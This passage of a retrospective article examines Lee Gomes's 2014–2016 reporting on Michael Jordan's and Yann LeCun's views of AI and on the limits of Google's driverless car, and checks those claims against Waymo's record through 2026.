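| Brain-inspired chips | "Likely to prove a fool's errand" | The work rests on faith, with "no clear reason" to expect success |
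| Computer vision | No further along than physics when Newton sat under his apple tree | Real and important progress on one class of problems, but far from all of vision |

Gomes took each image or idea from Jordan and removed its qualification. The headline is further from what Jordan said. He never used the word "delusions" in the transcript, nor "boondoggles", which appears in the line below the headline. The headline also counts big data among "huge engineering efforts", but Jordan's complaint was that big data did not yet have proper engineering.

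Gomes defended himself by listing six of Jordan's statements. Four were about the brain, one about vision and one about error bars, so the list supports the line about brain-inspired chips much better than it supports the word "delusions". He also cited Jordan's prediction of a winter, but by that Jordan meant a backlash that would hurt good projects.

The framing affected what people thought Jordan had said. *Machine Learning Expert Michael Jordan On the Delusions of Big Data*, a Slashdot post by a user called agent elevator, summarised the interview by repeating Gomes's opening almost word for word as Jordan's own view. Comments under Bob's post were more favourable to Gomes. One reader saw no glaring difference between the opening and the interview, and thought Jordan was now claiming to have meant something other than what he said, though another praised Jordan's answers and advised people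 to ignore "the interviewer's attempts to lead" him. Gelman thought that Jordan, Gomes and LeCun, who had joined the argument on Facebook, were saying much the same thing.

Gomes said he had congratulated the editor on the headline when he first saw it. He later accepted that the magazine could have shown Jordan the headline, and that changing "a word or two" would have prevented the quarrel.

### What machines could not do in 2014

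Gomes asked Jordan about an "epidemic of stories" claiming that computers could now see as well as people. Jordan said that machines could name an object in a picture but were far from handling cluttered scenes, or questions such as what would happen if someone sat on the object or put something on it. Gomes doubted even face recognition, which he thought needed clean images. Jordan called this an engineering problem and expected the results to improve over time.

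Jordan was right about the machines of 2014, but his description is now out of date. Current models describe crowded photographs, explain how the objects in them relate to each other and answer questions about what would happen if somebody moved one.

The same is true of his example from language. Jordan said that with a billion dollars he would work on getting computers to understand language, and gave a question that Google could not usefully answer: "What's the second-biggest city in California that is not near a river?" Search engines handled the word "not" badly. A chatbot in 2026 can interpret the question and reason through the candidates. Los Angeles, San Diego and San Jose all have rivers, so San Francisco is probably the largest city that qualifies, and the second-largest depends on how close counts as "near".

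Jordan expected researchers to start with one subject, such as geography, and slowly add others. Gomes found it "disappointing" that a billion dollars might buy a system that worked in only one domain. Developers have since built single models that answer questions on almost any subject, though they have spent far more than a billion dollars.

LeCun's forecast about training has held up better. In 2015, nearly all commercial systems learned from examples that people had labelled, such as a picture of a car paired with the word "car". He told Gomes that babies learn most things without labels and that industry would not always depend on labelled examples. Developers now do most of a language model's initial training by having it predict the next piece of ordinary text, which needs no human labels.

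Gomes remarked to Jordan that systems like Google's "would never be confused with being a human being". Jordan agreed, but expected people to hold natural conversations with machines one day. He thought this would come gradually, with no single moment at which a new intelligence appeared. Machines now hold such conversations, and people sometimes mistake them for human beings.

### The Singularity

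Gomes asked Jordan whether his opinion of someone in Silicon Valley would go up or down if that person said they believed in the Singularity. Jordan said that, luckily, he never met such people. "Oh, come on," Gomes replied, and asked twice more. Jordan finally said that the Singularity was partly philosophy and partly literature, like science fiction, rather than an academic discipline, and that as far as he could tell its followers produced no ideas for algorithms. He was judging the idea by its usefulness to his research and did not say whether the Singularity would happen.

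In the extracts that Carr published, Gomes asked LeCun why the Singularity was so popular in Silicon Valley. LeCun was puzzled by this too, but he argued against the idea, citing Neil Gershenfeld's observation that the first part of a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, looks a lot like an exponential. He argued that progress that seems to be exploding will probably meet some physical, economic or social limit and level off.

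On the simplest S-curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to progress toward the limit. A technology at 1% of its eventual limit still grows at 99% of its original rate, and at 10% it grows at 90%. Early observers therefore could not tell such a curve from an exponential, or tell that a limit was close. LeCun gave no date for a limit. In the 2017 chip article, Gomes reported that LeCun compared AI research to driving in fog, where one might hit another brick wall at any time.

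LeCun was blunter about Ray Kurzweil, the futurist most closely associated with the Singularity. He said that, as far as he could tell, Kurzweil had contributed nothing to the science of AI. One of Carr's readers thought this too harsh, because Kurzweil had pioneered machines that read printed text aloud for blind people. LeCun had acknowledged that some of Kurzweil's products were innovative, so he and the reader disagreed mainly about what counts as science.

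Gomes then suggested to LeCun that people would not be downloading their consciousness into computers in 30 years, and LeCun replied, "Not anytime soon." The 30 years end in 2045, so it is too early to say whether he was right.

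## How he reported the limits of Google's driverless car

In 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said driverless cars would be ready in five years, and in May 2014 he still hoped his prediction would come true. That month Google announced its future cars would have no steering wheel, because the company could not be sure that a person would always be ready to take over. Gomes, by then a freelancer, spent the summer and autumn of 2014 reporting on what the car could not yet do. Much of his evidence came from Chris Urmson, the project's director.

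### The prebuilt map

Many people imagined that the car looked at the road and decided what to do, much as a human driver does. In fact it depended on a prebuilt map, a detailed three-dimensional record of the road made in advance. Gomes described the process in MIT Technology Review's *Hidden Obstacles for Google’s Self-Driving Cars* (2014), published on 28 August, and more fully in an October article for Slate. *Moravec's Paradox and self-driving cars*, a blog post, reprints much of the Slate account:

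1. A vehicle carrying a bank of sensors drove each road several times and scanned it.
2. Computers and people went over the scans foot by foot and recorded the exact position of every traffic light, stop sign, crosswalk and lane marking.
3. Google loaded the finished map into the car's memory before a journey.
4. On the road, the car compared what it sensed with the map. It already knew about most of the things that stood still, so it could spend more of its computing power on things that moved.

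Gomes used the map to question a statistic Google often cited, that its cars had safely driven more than 700,000 miles. Google had mapped only a few thousand miles of road, mostly near its headquarters in Mountain View, California, and the cars had driven those same miles "over and over again". If the mapped roads totalled 3,500 miles, the cars had driven each mile about 200 times on average, and Google had mapped less than 0.1% of the 4 million miles of public road in the United States.

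The repeated trips were still useful evidence about traffic. A car that passes one junction two hundred times meets many different cyclists and lorries but only one set of traffic lights, and Google's car already had the position of the lights on its map. The total was therefore very weak evidence of how the car would manage on an unmapped road. California also required a person on board who could take control, so a safe mile there did not prove that the car would have been safe alone.

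### What Urmson acknowledged

Urmson was candid with Gomes about the car's other limits:

- Google had not yet driven in snow, and it did not test in heavy rain because it considered that unsafe.
- The car could not detect a pothole, or an open manhole with no cones around it. It could not tell a rock from a crumpled piece of paper, so it tried to steer around both.
- If a traffic light was missing from the map, the car might run a red light because it would not know to look for one. When the sun was directly behind a light, it could blind the cameras.
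- The car detected pedestrians as moving columns of pixels. It would not notice a police officer at the roadside waving for traffic to stop.
- It had become better at passing road crews, but Urmson said, "I could construct a construction zone that could befuddle the car."

Urmson suggested that some of these problems remained only because his engineers had not got to them yet. John Leonard, an MIT expert on driverless cars, was less confident. He wondered whether any existing sensors would let a car turn left across fast oncoming traffic.

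Gomes's best fact-checking concerned traffic lights. Urmson had told him that an unmapped light was "very unlikely", because building one takes long enough for Google to add it to the map. In his Slate article *Driving in Circles*, Gomes (2014) quoted Scott Heydt of Horizon Signal Technologies, which tows portable lights to roadworks and turns them on. Heydt said the company had just installed one in New Jersey, where a commuter could meet a light in the evening that had not been there in the morning. A Google spokesperson replied, "We will have to be ready for that."

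A note at the end of the August article states that editors updated it after Google supplied clarifying information, but not which sentences they changed. One passage says that the cars could detect almost all unmapped stop signs and would slow down at a complicated junction. It cites what "Google says", so it may be one of the additions, though that is a guess. Gomes also reported in August that a car alerted a team at Google whenever it encountered an unexpected new sign or pole, but in October he wrote that Google had not started working on how to keep the maps current. Both can be true if he meant a map of the whole country, but he did not explain this to Slate's readers.

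### "For many years, if ever"

Gomes also wrote in the Slate article that to handle everyday driving, the car would need a level of intelligence "that machines won't have for many years, if ever". He suggested that Google might end up with the equivalent of the Newton, a hand-held computer that Apple launched in 1993 and later abandoned.

The headlines were blunter than the article. The headline of Slate's web version, Gomes's *Google self-driving car* (2014), continued "It may never actually happen", which kept his "if ever" but dropped the "many years". Luzer's *Why the Autonomous Car Might Never Happen* reproduced the article's opening for the magazine Governing, and the line below its headline went further than Gomes had, with the claim that Google's car "will probably fail".

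Most of the limits on Urmson's list do not support the claim about intelligence. A car can see a pothole or cope with glare using sensors and software, without understanding the world as a person does. Gomes gave better support for the claim in another 2014 article, which MIT Technology Review Italia published in translation. He had attended a conference on automated driving, where Alberto Broggi of the University of Parma argued that recognising an object is much easier than understanding its context. For example, a car has to work out that a person waving an arm at the roadside is a police officer directing traffic. That October, Michael Jordan similarly told Gomes that machines could name objects but not make sense of cluttered scenes.

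The organisers asked the 500 experts at the conference when they would trust a driverless car to take their children to school. More than half answered 2030 at the earliest, and a fifth said not before 2040. Several told Gomes that they would not be surprised if such cars were limited for decades to places like campuses, with low speeds and little traffic. He was therefore reporting a common opinion among specialists, though he added the words "if ever" in Slate himself.

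### Templeton and The Economist reply

Brad Templeton, who writes about driverless cars, answered Gomes point by point. He disclosed that he had consulted for Google's car team and said he was not speaking for it. He predicted in *Are today's challenges of making robocars dealbreakers?* that cars able to drive almost everywhere would not arrive that decade, but less capable ones probably would, and that people would find them useful.

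Templeton argued that a driverless car does not need to go everywhere. Early ones would serve limited areas, and anyone going further would take a taxi or drive. When a car encountered something it could not interpret, it could stop safely or send pictures to a person elsewhere, who would give it guidance without steering it. If a camera could not confirm that a light was green, the car would wait. He admitted this would sometimes be annoying, but thought people would tolerate it if it was rare.

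He also defended the maps. Google's servers could process scans of each road from several angles without a time limit, so he argued that a car would always drive better with a map than without one. Human checking was the expensive part, and he expected better software to reduce it quickly. Even at 2014 prices, he wrote, mapping a road cost a tiny fraction of what building it did.

Templeton thought Gomes's largest mistake was to believe that Google had promised a complete product any day now. This was unfair, because Gomes had quoted a Google executive as saying the cars could "drive anywhere a car can legally drive", and he also had Brin's five-year forecast. Templeton's point that more successful hand-held devices had followed the Newton was stronger. He dated the Palm Pilot to nine years after the Newton failed, but it went on sale in 1996, only three years after the Newton's launch, so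 the correct dates help his argument.

After Gomes cited The Economist in Slate as an example of excessive optimism, it replied that human drivers also struggle with glare, bad weather and unfamiliar roads, and that they kill and maim millions of people a year. It added that a computer could at least follow instructions to be careful when confused, while people often carry on regardless. The Economist saw low wages as a bigger obstacle, because companies such as Uber would have less reason to replace drivers with costly machines if plenty of people would drive for little money.

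### Thirty years

In March 2016 Urmson spoke at South by Southwest, a festival in Austin, Texas. He said newspapers predicted that the cars would arrive in anywhere from three to thirty years, and "honestly, it's a bit of both". In *Google Self-Driving Car Will Be Ready Soon for Some, in Decades for Others*, Gomes (2016) reported for IEEE Spectrum that Google had never before suggested so long a wait. Urmson also said that the first cars might be limited to certain places and weather, starting with sunny regions and open roads. A blogger who reposted the passage wondered who would buy a car with such obvious flaws.

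Four months later Gomes gave his own view in a New York Times opinion piece, *Silicon Valley-driven hype for self-driving cars* (2016). It followed the death of Joshua Brown, who crashed in Florida while using Tesla's Autopilot, a system that steers but requires the driver to stay ready to take over. Gomes suggested that Brown may have been the first person to die because of a belief that driverless cars were nearly ready. He also checked Volvo's announcement that it would put 100 self-driving cars on the road in a trial called "Drive Me London". When he phoned the company, he learned that the cars would at first drive themselves only on motorways, and that people would do all the steering in London itself.

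Gomes considered motorways easy for driverless cars, because everyone moves in the same direction and there are no pedestrians, but he considered cities difficult. He thought nobody was close to building a car that could replace a New York cab driver in the rain. He reported Urmson's estimate of thirty years, added that "in 30 years" often turns out to mean never, and mentioned that less capable cars might come sooner.

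The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, objected that pessimists are often wrong about technology. Its best example came from two desert races for driverless vehicles organised by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. No vehicle finished in 2004, but five did in 2005. It also listed famous sceptics whose predictions had failed, but it wrongly dated Lord Kelvin's dismissal of X-rays to 1883, when X-rays were not discovered until 1895. Such a list cannot show how often sceptics are wrong, because it leaves out those who were right.

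### Waymo in 2026

Google's project became Waymo, a separate company also owned by Alphabet. It missed both early deadlines Gomes had reported. Brin's five years ended in 2017. Urmson had told Gomes that he wanted the cars ready by the time his 11-year-old son was 16, which meant about 2019. That year, according to the Star Tribune's *So where are all those driverless cars?*, Waymo's taxi service covered only part of Phoenix, accepted only approved users and still used safety drivers. Waymo opened driverless rides to the general public there in October 2020, so Templeton's forecast of limited driverless cars within the decade was nearly right.

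Sataua (2026) reported in Fortune, in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, that by November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. This is strong evidence against the claim in Slate, because machines can now carry passengers through ordinary city traffic. The first public service came six years after Gomes wrote. The experts who expected driverless cars to spend decades on quiet campuses were also wrong. The blogger had asked who would buy such a car. Nobody had to, because Waymo runs the cars as taxis and can decline trips they cannot make.

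Waymo's safety record is also much better evidence than the one Gomes criticised. By June 2026, its cars had driven more than 270 million miles with nobody at the wheel, nearly 400 times the total Google quoted in 2014. The company calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death. An independent study of about 50 million miles had similar results, with 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

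Gomes's objection to the 700,000 miles still applies in principle, because these miles were also driven on mapped roads. It matters less now, since passengers ride only on those roads. But where and when a car drives still affects any comparison with human drivers, and Waymo itself published a post about this in July 2026, *Not All Miles are Equal*. Bryan Reimer of MIT told Sataua that the software also keeps changing, so data from older miles may not apply to the current cars.

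Construction zones are the clearest point in Gomes's favour. On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on Highway 101 south of San Francisco. Six days later California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety", as ABC News reported in *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Waymo had already paused its freeway service in May to fix the same problem. The company pointed out that the latest incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, and it also stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets.

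The ban also weakens Templeton's argument and The Economist's, because a car can stop or ask for help only if it recognises that something is wrong, and these cars kept going. Yet Gomes was wrong about which roads would be harder. He had called freeways easy and considered city streets very difficult, but Waymo lost its freeway service while still operating on city streets.

The evidence on the other limits he reported is more mixed. The department also cited a Waymo car that tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles while they were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. The car failed to obey the police, though the situation was not exactly the one Gomes described, with an officer waving from the roadside. California has partly worked around the problem. Rules announced in April 2026 let emergency officials electronically order a company to clear its cars from an area within two minutes, according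 to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

Waymo says its software can tell snow, slush and ice apart and that heating elements help keep the sensors clear, according to The Robot Report. In July, Waymo wrote in *From the road* (2026) that it was preparing to run cars with nobody at the wheel in Denver, at first for employees. The three cities it opened to the public in October, San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, rarely or never see snow, so its business still partly fits Urmson's plan to start in fair weather. Heavy rain continued to cause trouble. Lawler, Bonifield and Hawkins (2026) noted in The Verge's *Google waymo* news feed that the cars needed a software update to stop them trying to drive through flooded roads.

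The same feed mentions a Waymo car that ran a red light at a busy junction in Dallas. It gives no cause, so the incident may not involve an unmapped light. Potholes are even harder to judge, because a car that hits one rarely appears in crash statistics.

### How far Waymo still depends on maps

Waymo still maps a new area before opening there. According to its website, the map records everything from lane markers to curbs, and the car matches it with live sensor data to work out exactly where it is. In 2026 the company had people driving its vehicles around Arlington and Alexandria, Virginia, to map both places, although the state did not yet allow driverless cars. Waymo (2020) compared the car to a person who has driven the same road hundreds of times and can concentrate on whatever has changed.

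According to that explanation, the car could also recognise a closure or construction zone missing from its map and adjust immediately. The freeway incidents show that it cannot do so reliably. But some of the arrangement works as Templeton expected. According to Let's Talk Self-Driving, an education campaign Waymo launched, a car that detects a change in the road can choose another route and alert the operations centre. Remote staff can help when a car has a problem, which is one reason Reimer prefers to call the technology "highly automated" rather than autonomous.

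Mapping has clearly become practical on a much larger scale than in 2014, when Google admitted to Gomes that its method was too inefficient for the whole country. But Waymo's expansion does not show what a mile of map costs, so Templeton's prediction about price remains unconfirmed. Ride numbers also do not settle The Economist's point about wages, because they do not show whether a driverless trip is cheaper to provide than one with a driver.

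The service is also far from national. Before the ban, Waymo offered freeway travel in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?* quotes a new forecast that Urmson, who left Google's project in 2016, made in 2019. He expected driverless cars in a handful of American cities within five to ten years, and Waymo has already passed that mark. He thought they would be everywhere in 30 to 50 years, which means 2049 at the earliest.
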